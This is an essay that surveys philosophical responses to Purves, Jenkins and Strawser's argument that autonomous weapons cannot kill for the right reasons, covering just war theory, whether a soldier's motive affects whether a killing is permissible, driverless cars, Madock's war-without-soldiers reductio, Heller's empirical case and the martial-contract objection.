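# Responses to the Argument That Autonomous Weapons Cannot Act for the Right Reasons

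## What Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued in 2015

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Most of the moral debate about such weapons concerns whether they would mistake civilians for soldiers, how much force they would use, and who would be responsible for the deaths they caused. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) raised an objection that would apply even if the weapons made no mistakes. They argued that even if a machine killed exactly the people a conscientious soldier would kill, it would not kill them for the right reasons, and that this alone counts against using it in war.

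Purves, Jenkins and Strawser wrote while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations, was pressing for an international ban. Many people shared the campaign's aversion to autonomous weapons, but the philosophical arguments for it often seemed weak to the three, and they tried to supply better ones. Governments still have no common rules. In Geneva on November 21, 2026, they gave themselves two years to propose regulations, which may or may not be binding, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

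### Weapons and just war

The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same definition of AWS in 2012, and the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch use variants of it. It covers more weapons than people tend to expect. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) lists some that have existed for decades, such as the close-in guns most navies use to shoot down incoming missiles. *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki 2021) reserves the term AWS for weapons that leave humans out of the loop altogether. It excludes such guns because a human supervisor stays "on the loop" and can veto an attack.

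Purves and colleagues also had in mind a weapon more advanced than a ship's gun. It makes sophisticated decisions, possibly in ways its makers cannot follow, but only within a narrow domain. It can pick targets but cannot play chess, diagnose an illness or hold a convincing conversation. They called this "weak AI", and their claims about what machines cannot do are about machines of this kind.

The rest of their vocabulary comes from the long tradition of just war theory. *Jus ad bellum* covers when going to war is just. A state needs a just cause, for instance, and the standard one is defense against invasion. *Jus in bello* covers how a war may be fought. Its main principles are discrimination, which forbids attacks on civilians and on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, and proportionality, which limits the harm an attack may do to what its military purpose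 can justify.

Those who fight must also have the right intention, meaning that they must fight for the sake of the just cause and not use it as cover for conquest or revenge. Traditionally, this requirement belongs to *jus ad bellum* and applies to rulers. Philosophers dispute whether it also binds individual soldiers, which matters a lot here because an AWS does not start wars.

A pro tanto reason is a reason that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a pro tanto reason to go. If someone collapses on the way, the need to help them outweighs the promise, but the promise still counts, which is why you owe your friend an apology.

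### Moral judgment and the three kinds of mistake

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser made two arguments in their 2015 paper. In the anti-codifiability argument, they claimed that nobody can reduce moral judgment to a list of rules. They thought a machine can only follow rules, so they concluded that it cannot judge whether to fire as a human does.

They drew support for the claim about morality from philosophers who agree on little else. Some, such as Jonathan Dancy, distrust moral principles in general and would be expected to agree. But John Stuart Mill, who accepted moral principles, conceded that rules of conduct always need exceptions. W. D. Ross held that when duties conflict, a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion about which weighs more. Brad Hooker, who thinks right action is a matter of following the best rules, accepts that it can take imagination and judgment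 to see whether a rule applies. The argument relies heavily on Hooker's concession. Madock (2024) explains in *Robot warfare* that even a machine with a complete list of moral rules would still have to apply them, and in Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's view it could not deliberate about that as a human soldier does.

The argument's claim about machines is weaker than its claim about moral judgment. It may well be true that no list of rules captures moral judgment. But it follows that no machine can match moral judgment only if machines work from rules that somebody could write down. A system that learns from examples is not given such rules and does not obviously work from them. Someone who accepts everything Mill and Ross said about rules could still expect a trained machine to reach the same verdicts as a thoughtful person.

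Purves and colleagues did not need to win this point, and their sorting of mistakes shows why. They distinguished three kinds:

- An empirical mistake is an error about the facts. A sentry takes a shepherd's staff for a rifle.
- A practical mistake is an error in carrying out a decision. The sentry sees correctly, decides correctly, and reacts too late.
- A moral mistake is an error in the moral judgment itself. The sentry knows all the facts and still gives a bystander's life too little weight.

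Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expected machines to do well at avoiding empirical and practical mistakes, perhaps better than people, because machines do not get tired, bored or angry, can take in more information than a human, and react almost at once. They did not expect the same for moral mistakes, because of the anti-codifiability argument. But that objection would weaken if machines turned out to make few moral mistakes, or none. They therefore added an argument that assumes the machine makes no empirical, practical or moral mistakes.

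### The right-reasons argument

The argument is short:

1. Whoever or whatever decides to kill in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. An AWS decides to kill, but it cannot do so for the right reasons, because it does not act for reasons at all.
3. So there is a pro tanto moral reason against deploying AWS to make such decisions.

This argument does not depend on how often the machine errs. Someone who thinks the anti-codifiability argument fails completely, and who expects AWS to make the same choices as the best human soldiers, can still accept both premises. The objection concerns an agent's reasons, which can differ even when the actions are the same.

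However, the premises are about the agent that kills, so they don't by themselves establish a conclusion about the people who send it to kill. The argument relies on two thought experiments to make that connection.

In the Racist Soldier case, a man hates an ethnic group and longs to kill its members, but knows he would not get away with it in peacetime. Then a neighboring state, whose people mostly belong to that group, invades his country. He joins the army, which has a just cause, and kills scores of enemy soldiers, each out of hatred. He attacks only combatants and uses no more force than the rules allow, so he breaks no principle of *jus in bello*. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser expected readers to find something wrong with sending this man to fight. Since his targets and conduct are permissible, they concluded that the problem lies in his reasons.

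So far, the Racist Soldier case shows at most that acting for bad reasons matters. A machine has no bad reasons, such as hatred, so a defender of AWS could fairly say that the case supports using robots.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser answer this with the Sociopathic Soldier, who feels no hatred and takes no pleasure in harm, but does not treat the fact that an act would hurt someone as a reason against doing it. His country, too, is defending itself against an invader. He joins up, perhaps because he loves following orders, and kills scores of enemy soldiers. He is good at it because he has no sense that their suffering is bad. Like the racist, he respects discrimination and proportionality, but not on moral grounds. If deploying him is still troubling, then failing to act for moral reasons is enough to make it so, even without a wicked motive, and a machine does not act for moral reasons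 either.

Madock is not quite right to describe this soldier as killing indiscriminately and for no reason at all. In the full text of the case, which Dombrovszki quotes, the soldier obeys the rules on whom he may kill. Without that stipulation, readers would object to his conduct, and the case would show nothing about reasons. He also has reasons of a kind, if he loves following orders, but not moral ones. The argument therefore needs one more small step to get from him to a machine that has no reasons at all. That step is probably harmless, because it is hard to see how taking away his fondness for orders would make deploying him any better.

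A more serious doubt is that readers may be recoiling from a human being who ought to have moral reasons and doesn't, rather than from the absence of moral reasons itself, since nobody recoils from a landslide because it lacks them.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser anticipated another objection, that real armies already contain sociopaths. They replied that expecting a few to get through recruitment is different from adopting a policy of fielding them in large numbers, and that deploying AWS would be a policy. They used the same distinction in their example of the racist soldier, asking readers to imagine a state that sends racists to war as official policy, so that nobody can dismiss the soldier's hatred as a private failing.

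### Support for the premise about reasons

Purves and colleagues first cited the founders of the just war tradition to support the claim that a killer's reasons matter. Augustine, in a letter to the Roman general Boniface, urged that soldiers kill the enemy out of necessity and not by their own will. Thomas Aquinas made right intention a separate condition of just war, so a wicked intention can make a war unjust even when it has a just cause and a lawful ruler's backing.

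Aquinas, however, was writing about waging war, and the premise needs a requirement that applies to a soldier choosing a target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser turned to Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro for this. In a 1972 essay on massacre in war, Nagel argued that hostility is a relation between persons, and that what one person does to another in war must be justified by facts about that other person rather than by a gain in the general welfare. In 2012, Asaro made a related case against letting machines make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki observes that traditional just war theory does not require right reasons in every act of combat. That seems correct, so the premise has to be defended on its merits rather than by appeal to that tradition.

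Purves, Jenkins and Strawser supported their objection mostly by appealing to ordinary moral life. In an example they borrowed from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, one person gives Mary flowers to cheer her up, and another gives her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous. The first giver acts generously and the second spitefully. They also noted that their objection fits the work of Julia Markovits, who holds that an action has moral worth when the agent performs it for the reasons that make it right. On her view, an AWS could do the right thing, but its actions would never have moral worth.

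This last piece of support is weaker than it looks. For Markovits, moral worth concerns how much credit an agent deserves, and giving someone flowers out of spite may still be permissible. Showing that an AWS's killings would lack moral worth therefore does not by itself show that anyone has a reason to keep it out of the war. Critics have pressed this objection strongly.

### Why a machine has no reasons

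The premise that AWS act for no reasons means that they do not act on reasons, even though there is always some reason why a machine does what it does. A cold room explains why a thermostat turns on the heating, but the thermostat does not act on the cold, as a person does who gets up to close the window. Philosophers disagree about how to account for this difference, so Purves and colleagues used two accounts and argued that machines do not act for reasons on either.

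On the account usually traced to Donald Davidson, to act for a reason is to act from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. For example, a person closes the window because she wants to be warm and believes that closing it will help. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser denied that autonomous weapons have beliefs or desires. They disagreed on this with Robert Sparrow, whose earlier objection to such weapons assumed that advanced machines would have both, at least in scare quotes.

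On the rival account, to act for a reason is to take some consideration *as* a reason. T. M. Scanlon thinks this means having a belief-like attitude about what counts in favor of an action. Mark Schroeder thinks it means that the consideration strikes the agent as salient, so that she finds herself thinking about it when deciding what to do. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that a machine can have neither attitude. It detects that a man is carrying a rifle, and this changes what it does, but it does not regard the rifle as a justification for killing him.

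All of this assumes that the right internal machinery is not enough for having a mind. Philosophers who think a belief is whatever state plays the role of a belief will reject that assumption. A targeting system that stores a map of enemy positions and steers by it has a state that plays at least part of that role. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser knew that some people expect engineers to replicate the human mind one day, but set them aside as a small minority whose view faces well-known counterexamples. They described this dispute more than they argued for their side of it. But even if an AWS had "beliefs" in Sparrow's scare-quoted sense, that would not be enough for it to act for the right reasons. It would also need to grasp that a human life counts against firing, which the Sociopathic Soldier cannot do despite having many beliefs and desires.

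### How strong the conclusion is

Critics often miss that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser explicitly said they were not arguing for an absolute prohibition. Their reason against AWS is pro tanto, and it would be outweighed if, for example, AWS made far fewer moral or practical mistakes than human soldiers. But they insisted that the reason would remain even if better sensors and software outweighed it.

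Purves, Jenkins and Strawser apply this to landmines. A mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would be open to an objection that an ordinary mine escapes. That doesn't mean armies must stick with ordinary mines, because those kill children and the smarter mine would be an improvement in that respect. The objection has to be weighed against other considerations.

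Purves, Jenkins and Strawser treated driverless cars similarly. Such cars may also have to "choose" who dies in a crash, but people build them for peaceful ends, and lethal choices would be rare and incidental to their purpose. If that contrast failed, the authors were prepared to let the objection count against the cars as well.

Madock nevertheless presents both arguments as attempts to prove AWS impermissible. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are partly to blame for this, because they wrote flatly in the passage he quotes on the Racist Soldier that it "would be wrong to deploy AWS", and left most of their qualifications to the end of the paper.

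Elsewhere, writers tend to cite the paper in passing, and for points other than the right-reasons argument. Writers on whether machines can be moral agents cite it for the view that moral judgment requires conscious experience, which belongs with the anti-codifiability argument. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites it next to the remark that if robots never erred, nobody would have cause to worry about their mistakes. That is true, but the right-reasons argument still applies to a robot that never errs.

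Direct replies are few. They include:

- 2018: Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that an AWS makes decisions of its own, as distinct from those of the people behind it.
- 2020: Purves and Jenkins return to the subject with Michael Skerker and rest the objection on what combatants owe one another.
- 2021: Dombrovszki doubts that right intention binds soldiers.
- 2022: Young, in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, questions the standard by comparing machines with human soldiers.
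- 2024: Madock tests the argument on an imagined war that machines fight without any humans present.

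## Does a soldier's motive affect whether a killing is permissible?

Philosophers were debating whether motive affects permissibility long before the question was applied to autonomous weapons. A doctor who saves a choking stranger to impress the other diners seems to have done the right thing, even if we think a little less of her. If killing in war works the same way, a soldier's reasons affect what we should think of him but not whether he may kill. That would undermine the right-reasons argument, because an autonomous weapon's lack of reasons would be no objection to what it does.

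Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon defended roughly the view that motive does not affect whether an act is permissible. Thomas Hurka and Michael Slote, whom Purves, Jenkins and Strawser cite, connect an act's rightness to its motive to different degrees. All four published the relevant work before 2015, so none of it is a reply to the right-reasons argument.

### Motive, character and permission

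In her 1991 essay *Self-Defense*, Thomson imagined a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. He asks whether he may do it. Thomson thought it would be very odd to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend, and that he should examine his own mind to find out. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. A bad intention would be a reason to think badly of the pilot, but it would not change the answer to his question.

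In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), Scanlon separated what a person may do from how well the person decided to do it. He thought that an agent's reasons seldom affect whether an act is permissible, though they do affect its meaning, or its significance for the people involved. He allowed exceptions. An intention can affect permissibility because it predicts what someone will do next. And sometimes an act is wrong partly because of what it expresses, as when an employer turns away an applicant out of racial contempt.

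Both exceptions could explain why people object to sending the Racist Soldier to war. We expect a man who kills out of hatred to shoot prisoners when nobody is watching, whatever the example stipulates, and a state that knowingly sends him seems to endorse his contempt. But neither explanation applies to a machine, which has no hatred to act on or express.

Hurka's account of rightness and virtue in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* gives the right-reasons argument less support than it needs. He defines the two separately, each by its relation to some more basic moral concept, while some philosophers define virtuous motives as those that lead to right acts and others define right acts as those that come from virtuous motives. His account explains why rightness and virtue often go together without making either a condition of the other. It implies that a soldier's hatred can be a moral fault even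 though the killing is right.

Slote's view would help the argument much more. As Purves, Jenkins and Strawser read him, an act is right only if it is virtuously motivated, so no killing by an AWS could ever be right. But *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* illustrates a strange consequence of this view with a man who loves hurting strangers and is waiting in a park for joggers. He can attack them out of malice or let them pass out of some deplorable concern for himself, and he has no better motive available. If rightness depends on motive, he acts wrongly whatever he does, yet he plainly ought to let them pass. W. D. Ross had made the related point that acting from a good motive cannot be a duty, because people cannot summon a motive at will.

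If an AWS cannot act for reasons, it can hardly have a duty to do so, which is a difficulty for the premise that whoever or whatever decides to kill ought to do so for the right reasons. The premise makes more sense as a claim about the people who decide what to send into battle, because a government can decline to buy weapons that have no motives, even though it cannot make its soldiers' motives pure.

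The remaining support for the premise comes from cases in which changing only the motive seems to make a right act wrong. Van Zyl (2010) examined several of these cases in *Motive and right action* and argued that each has another explanation.

### Good agents and good acts

Wood (2018), in *Deploying Racist Soldiers*, made this objection against the 2015 paper. He argued that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mistake what makes an agent morally good for what makes an act morally good, and that their main argument undermines their conclusion. In his view, the morality of actions in war ultimately depends on outcomes, but reasons still matter in practice because they strongly affect how people fight.

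Wood's point about practice seems right, and it explains much of the unease about the Racist Soldier. His claim that only outcomes count is stronger than his objection requires, because someone can agree with him about motives and still reject it. Thomson, for example, denied that intentions settle what people may do, but thought people have rights that limit what others may do to them for the sake of a better result.

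Showing that motives rarely settle anything is also easier than showing that they never matter. If a general had to send one of two soldiers, and knew that they would do exactly the same things but that one of them hated the enemy, many people would want him to send the other, if only as a tie-breaker, and a pro tanto reason can be that weak.

Bazargan-Forward (2023), in *Ulterior Motives and Moral Injury in War*, discusses a case that challenges the idea that one person's motives give another person a reason to act. You can stop only one of two poisoners. One will maliciously cause a stranger ten hours of extreme pain, and the other will accidentally cause a different stranger eleven hours of it. Both victims will blame bad food. Presumably you should stop the accidental poisoner, because the harm is greater. Some philosophers would conclude that motives give moral reasons only to the people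 who have them. On this view, the Racist Soldier has a reason to change his motives, but they give his general no reason to leave him at home.

The conclusion is hasty. If both poisons caused ten hours of pain, many people would rather stop the malicious poisoner. A general also sends a soldier to fight, which is more than failing to stop him. The case does suggest that the reason to stop the malicious poisoner is weak, because a single extra hour of pain outweighs it.

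### Does right intention apply to soldiers?

Dombrovszki accepts that intentions matter in everyday morality, including in the example of Mary's flowers, but doubts that they matter in the same way for soldiers. He argues that right intention is required of the politicians and military leaders who take a country to war, and that an autonomous weapon has no part in that decision. Once the war has begun, the chain of command makes commanders responsible, so it is plausibly enough for them to give their orders with the right intention.

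He is right about where the requirement usually belongs, but the tradition is less uniform than he suggests. Public Discourse (2014) discusses the claim by Nigel Biggar, a theologian who defends just war, that soldiers ought not to intend to kill their enemy. The reviewer agrees, following Aquinas's idea that a killing is permissible only if the killer does not intend the death. This rule applies to soldiers in battle, but it forbids aiming at death, and a machine with no intentions cannot break it. So right intention can apply to soldiers without being a reason to object to AWS.

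Intention also differs from motive. According to America Magazine, an intention is what you are going to do, and a motive is why. On that reading, the Racist Soldier might well satisfy the requirement of right intention, since he intends to fight enemy combatants within the rules. His hatred is a motive, which the requirement would not cover.

Some philosophers would drop the requirement even for leaders. Janzen (2016), in *A Critique of the Right Intention Condition*, argued that it adds nothing essential to assessing whether a war is just. Purves and Jenkins, two of the people behind the right-reasons argument, published their own criticism of the requirement that same year, soon after citing it in support of their argument. *Right Intention* (2018), a reply to all three philosophers, counts Purves and Jenkins's criticism among the "sustained attacks" on the criterion. Their positions are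 consistent, because someone can doubt that a state's motives make its war unjust and still care about the reasons of the individual who kills. But their criticism is another reason not to rest the right-reasons argument on the authority of the tradition.

Dombrovszki writes as if commanders bear responsibility instead of their soldiers, but international law can hold both responsible for a war crime. A soldier who carries out a manifestly unlawful order cannot use that order as a defense.

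Bazargan-Forward offers a better account of how a commander's reasons could matter. A captain orders a pilot to bomb a munitions factory, knowing it will also kill dozens of villagers. The bombing is permissible, given that it will help end an unjust war. The captain secretly wants the villagers dead, while the pilot wants only to destroy the factory. Bazargan-Forward says that the two have divided the work of a single agent, with the captain deliberating and the pilot executing. Because the pilot accepts the captain's authority, the order gives him reason both to act and to set aside certain considerations against acting. His conduct therefore has the purpose of killing the villagers, even though he doesn't know it.

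If bad purposes can pass down the chain of command, good ones presumably can too, which would support Dombrovszki. A machine cannot accept anyone's authority, but its makers built it to carry out its commander's decisions, which seems close enough.

The captain chose the factory, but an AWS selects its own targets. Its commander may therefore have an excellent reason for the mission without having any reason to kill one person rather than another. This matters a great deal in a city, but hardly at all at sea, where everyone within reach may be aboard an enemy warship.

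Bazargan-Forward also thinks that a soldier may permissibly kill people who are carrying out a genocide even if her leaders' aims are selfish, though not if those aims are manifestly evil. If only evil aims can make such a killing wrong, an autonomous weapon's lack of aims does not make it wrong. Young argues in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) that having no aims may even be an advantage.

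Purves, Jenkins and Strawser anticipated the objection that soldiers act as agents of the state, so their private intentions don't matter. They replied that we still care about a police officer's intentions when he is carrying out his duties. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether motive affects permissibility. If an officer catches a burglar in the act and enjoys arresting him because he dislikes the man, we think worse of the officer but still want the burglar arrested. If an officer's dislike of one race leads him to stop only drivers of that race, we object to the stops themselves, but here his motive has changed whom he stops.

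Their other reply was the Racist Policy case, in which the state endorses the soldiers' hatred. The case is persuasive, but mostly because the state is acting badly. A government that deploys autonomous weapons to spare civilians does not endorse any such hatred. If it deployed them because it did not care who died, the objection would be to the government's reasons and would apply equally if it sent human soldiers.

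Dombrovszki therefore has the stronger argument about right intention. His remark that the likeness between an AWS and a sociopath is "not a bug, but a feature" is less convincing. He means that militaries want machines that follow directions precisely and have no moral sense of their own, and he complains that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser disregard the intentions of the machines' builders. But they object to sending such an agent to kill, and making the agent that way on purpose is no defense, just as an army could not defend sending sociopaths to kill by saying it had recruited them deliberately.

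### Driverless cars

Dombrovszki mainly aims to show that critics of autonomous weapons apply a double standard. He argues that most of their objections, such as the risk of hacking or malfunction, apply equally to driverless cars, which philosophers tend to welcome. He credits Purves, Jenkins and Strawser with noticing the problem and trying to find an objection that applies only to weapons. He thinks they failed, because a car that makes life-and-death choices also makes them without moral reasons.

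Purves, Jenkins and Strawser distinguish driverless cars from AWS by the cars' peaceful purpose and the rarity of their lethal decisions. Dombrovszki objects that combatants are legitimate targets, so the comparison of lethal decisions should count only accidental killings of non-combatants. He admits that AWS would still fare somewhat worse, but says that they need to explain how many lethal decisions are acceptable over a machine's lifetime. He also argues that AWS can serve good purposes, since an army in a just war may deploy them to protect civilians and bring peace sooner.

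His way of counting begs the question because it leaves out the deaths of combatants. According to the right-reasons argument, even a legitimate target should be killed only if someone acting for the right reasons decides on it. A pro tanto objection also doesn't need to set a maximum number of lethal decisions, since it can grow weightier as the number rises.

His argument about purpose is stronger. The people who deploy an AWS may have admirable aims, and the people who sell driverless cars may only want money. But the two machines differ in how they bring about deaths. When a car swerves toward one pedestrian to avoid five, the purpose is not to kill anyone, and its maker would be glad if the pedestrian jumped clear, whereas an AWS that fires at a soldier has failed at its task if he escapes unharmed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could restrict their premise to decisions to kill, rather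 than decisions that foreseeably lead to a death.

They don't strictly need that restriction, though, because they thought that any machine making life-and-death decisions, including a car, should have to meet a high standard. That position is reasonable if the objection can be outweighed, since a car that prevented many crashes would still be worth having. So their argument about cars is stronger than Dombrovszki's. But a defender of AWS can likewise reply that weapons that spared enough civilians would be worth having.

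### A war without soldiers

Madock attacks the argument with a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by showing that it leads to a contradiction. He imagines an "ideal warfare scenario" in which all soldiers stay home and autonomous weapons fight one another in a zone without civilians. The nations have agreed to fight this way and will respect the result, much as people once settled quarrels by a duel between champions. Madock also stipulates that the machines follow the rules of *jus in bello* and that no tyrant comes to power as a result. The fighting damages only the machines and other government property.

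His argument then runs as follows:

1. Assume the ideal war.
2. Assume that the right-reasons argument is correct.
3. A war without death is morally permissible.
4. So the ideal war is permissible.
5. The ideal war involves deploying AWS.
6. If the right-reasons argument is correct, deploying AWS is impermissible, because they cannot act for the right reasons.
7. So the ideal war is impermissible.

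Steps 4 and 7 contradict each other, so Madock must reject one of the assumptions behind them. He keeps the ideal war, which is unlikely but logically possible. He also keeps step 3, since he thinks the suffering and death in war are what make it wrong. He therefore rejects the right-reasons argument. He uses the same method against Sparrow's objections to autonomous weapons. He adds that he is not recommending the weapons and that he wants philosophers to look harder for whatever makes deploying them wrong.

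Step 6 omits the pro tanto qualification. Restoring it reduces step 7 to the claim that something counts against the ideal war, which could still be permissible.

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, published in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) also describes the argument as one for impermissibility. He concludes that there is very good reason to think it is unsound, meaning that it has a false premise or its conclusion does not follow.

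Madock could try to repair his reductio by strengthening step 3. He asks who would object if all the world's soldiers could stay home and let robots fight, and he might say that nothing counts against such a war. A pro tanto reason would then be enough to produce a contradiction. But the repaired version also fails, because the right-reasons argument is about decisions to kill people, and nobody in the ideal war makes such a decision. One machine destroying another is not a killing in the relevant sense. Madock is right that removing the humans would not change a machine's capacity to act for reasons, but the incapacity was never objectionable by itself, just as it is not objectionable in a dishwasher.

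Madock claims more generally that the capacity to act for reasons has at best a derivative connection with justice in war, and that minimizing human harm matters most. A test of this claim has to involve a war with people in it. Suppose a country could send either conscientious soldiers or AWS, and the same people on both sides would die either way. If reasons matter only through their effects on human harm, the country has no moral ground for preferring the soldiers. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would say that it does. Someone who agrees with them can still accept that minimizing harm matters most, because the harm in this case is equal.

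## Do human soldiers act for better reasons than machines?

Even if a soldier's reasons matter, that doesn't show that armies should prefer soldiers to machines, because a machine that cannot kill for the right reasons cannot kill for the wrong ones either. It will never shoot anyone out of hatred, to avenge a friend, or for fun. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, conceded that the right-reasons argument therefore "cuts both ways". Purves and Jenkins, who had helped to invent the argument five years earlier, now thought its success depended partly on why most soldiers kill. If most soldiers kill from evil motives, anyone who worries about wrong reasons should welcome their replacement by machines.

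Young goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* Ordinary soldiers are likely to act for the right reasons, but nobody can guarantee it, so he thinks it is morally better to send machines that cannot act for the wrong ones. If reasons are all that matters, only an ideal army would be a better choice than machines. He adds that even the preference for an ideal army is open to the objection that machines would save lives.

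Young also considers whether a weapon's behavior directly expresses its commanders' reasons for deploying it. Dombrovszki, who thinks it is enough for commanders to give their orders with the right intention, could use this idea to defend autonomous weapons. A critic could reply that a weapon would carry out a vicious commander's wishes where a soldier might refuse. Young denies that the idea is a reason to prefer human troops, whether ordinary or ideal. He seems right, if only because vicious commanders have usually been able to find soldiers who will obey.

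### How bad are bad reasons?

Whether machines do better than ordinary soldiers depends on how bad it is to kill for a wrong reason, and on whether killing for no reason is also bad. Suppose an army has to make 100 decisions to kill, and the same people will die whoever makes them. Soldiers would kill 80 for the right reasons and 20 for the wrong ones, while machines would kill all 100 for no reason. Each killing for the right reasons scores +1.

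| Score for a wrong reason | Soldiers' total | Machines' total if no reason is neutral (0) | Machines' total if no reason is bad (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | +40 | 0 | −100 |
| −6 | −40 | 0 | −100 |
| −10 | −120 | 0 | −100 |

If acting for no reason is neutral, machines do better than human soldiers once a wrong reason is more than four times as bad as a right reason is good. That threshold rises to nine times if acting for no reason is itself bad, as the Sociopathic Soldier suggests. Nobody knows how to measure how good or bad a reason is, or what share of soldiers really kill for bad reasons, though surveys of soldiers' conduct offer some hints about the share.

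Young allows that ideal troops would act for better reasons than machines, which implies that a right reason is better than no reason. This is a problem for him, because an army could then be better than machines in this respect without being ideal. Suppose 99 soldiers in 100 acted for the right reasons, the other acted for a wrong one, and acting for no reason were neutral. Machines would be better only if a wrong reason were more than 99 times as bad as a right one is good. Someone could coherently reply that no amount of well-motivated killing makes up for a single killing done out of hatred, but that is an extreme view.

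### Real soldiers and imaginary ones

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imaginary soldier. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he describes this soldier as someone who sees the battlefield accurately, reasons well, is immune to fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that real people are nothing like this, especially in combat. Heller expects that machines will eventually comply with the laws of war better than humans do.

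Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, answer that no criticism they know of depends on soldiers being good, or even mostly good. Their concern is that a machine has no conception of the value of a life or the horror of a violent death. They discuss "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at an area without knowing who is there. Even these soldiers understand what it is to kill a person.

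In his reply, *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller says that his case is consequentialist and therefore empirical. An army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. Autonomous weapons may meet this standard soon in the air and at sea, but in close fighting in a dense city they may take decades to meet it or never do so. He asks what the moral argument against the machines is if their errors kill fewer civilians than soldiers' errors do. He accuses his critics of "anthropo-optimism", a faith in human beings that no evidence could change.

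Heller is right that soldiers are not at their best in battle, but much of his evidence is about misjudging facts and missing targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser already expected machines to do better on both counts. Anger and prejudice matter more for their argument, because these can be a soldier's reasons for killing as well as causes of error. Heller also complains that deontological objections would forbid autonomous weapons even when using them would spare civilians, but a pro tanto objection can be outweighed, so it need not forbid their use.

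Marta Bo, another of Heller's critics, points out that the people who choose and label a weapon's training data can build their biases into the weapon. This is a bigger problem for Young than for Heller. Heller responds that human soldiers are biased too, which is a reasonable answer if the question is who makes fewer mistakes. But Young argues for machines on the grounds that they cannot act for the wrong reasons. Biased training data could make a weapon quicker to fire on members of an ethnic group even though it cannot hate them, and the absence of hatred would not protect them.

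Schwarz and Renic, for their part, still need to explain why a soldier's understanding matters if it doesn't change whom he shoots.

### Giving up the right not to be killed

Skerker and colleagues start their explanation from a puzzle about war. Killing people normally wrongs them, so why doesn't a soldier wrong an enemy soldier by shooting him in battle?

Their answer starts from a duty everyone has to support just institutions, because these protect other people's rights. This duty includes giving up certain claims against the people who work for those institutions. For example, a suspect has no complaint against an officer who follows the rules when arresting him, even though a stranger who did the same would wrong him. The duty extends across borders, which is why tourists have to obey foreign police. It also applies to soldiers in war. Each army protects its own people, so we can think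 of its soldiers as giving up their right not to be targeted by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, in return for those enemies doing the same.

Skerker and colleagues call this arrangement the martial contract, which soldiers accept tacitly by enlisting. (The paper sets conscripts aside.) Soldiers don't give up their right to life altogether, since that would allow anyone to kill them. A civilian who shoots a law-abiding soldier still wrongs him, and so does an enemy who kills him wantonly or with needless cruelty.

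The argument against autonomous weapons then goes like this:

1. When a soldier gives up his right not to be targeted, somebody else gains permission to target him.
2. Only someone who can bear duties can have such a permission.
3. Bearing duties requires the capacity to act for moral reasons, which requires an appreciation of the value of human life.
4. An AWS has no such capacity, so soldiers cannot give up their right to it.
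5. An officer's own permission to kill does not allow him to hand the task to something that could not have that permission.
6. So an officer who deploys an AWS against soldiers violates their rights.

Skerker and colleagues set conditions for bearing duties that small children and dogs do not meet. On their account, someone who bears duties must be able to act intentionally, understand roughly how her actions affect others, and form intentions in response to reasons. She must also have interests of her own, appreciate the rights and duties that relate to those interests, and be able to restrain herself for other people's sake.

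They support step 5 by comparing the officer to an accountant, who may read a client's financial papers but may not send them to another firm. An ordinary rifle raises no such problem, because the soldier who fires it chooses the target. The same is true of a missile officer on a submarine, however far away the target is.

Skerker and colleagues write that "it is the capacity to act for moral reasons that matters", not whether soldiers exercise it. This view avoids the objection that machines lack bad reasons as well as good ones, because it makes the share of well-motivated soldiers irrelevant. In the illustration, all 100 soldiers presumably have the capacity, including the 20 who kill for the wrong reasons, and none of the machines do.

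But the view can't explain what is wrong with deploying the Racist Soldier. He is an adult who could act for moral reasons but doesn't, and he follows the rules, so the martial contract gives him the same permission to kill as any other soldier. Skerker and colleagues do exclude killers who "cannot see their enemy as morally valuable", and perhaps some racists fit this description. If so, many ordinary soldiers may fit it too after months of propaganda calling the enemy vermin. The comparison with machines would then depend on facts about soldiers again.

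The view handles the Sociopathic Soldier case better. Skerker and colleagues include sociopaths who enjoy killing among those to whom nobody can give up the right. They think a machine is in an even worse position than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

The martial contract also assumes the moral equality of combatants, which the philosopher Jeff McMahan and others reject. They think that a soldier defending his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right not to be killed. If so, the invaders wrong him by killing him, whether they use rifles or robots. The invaders, however, make themselves liable to attack by taking part in a serious wrong, so the defenders do not seem to need anything further from them before sending a machine. If McMahan is right, then, this objection to autonomous weapons fails whichever side uses them.

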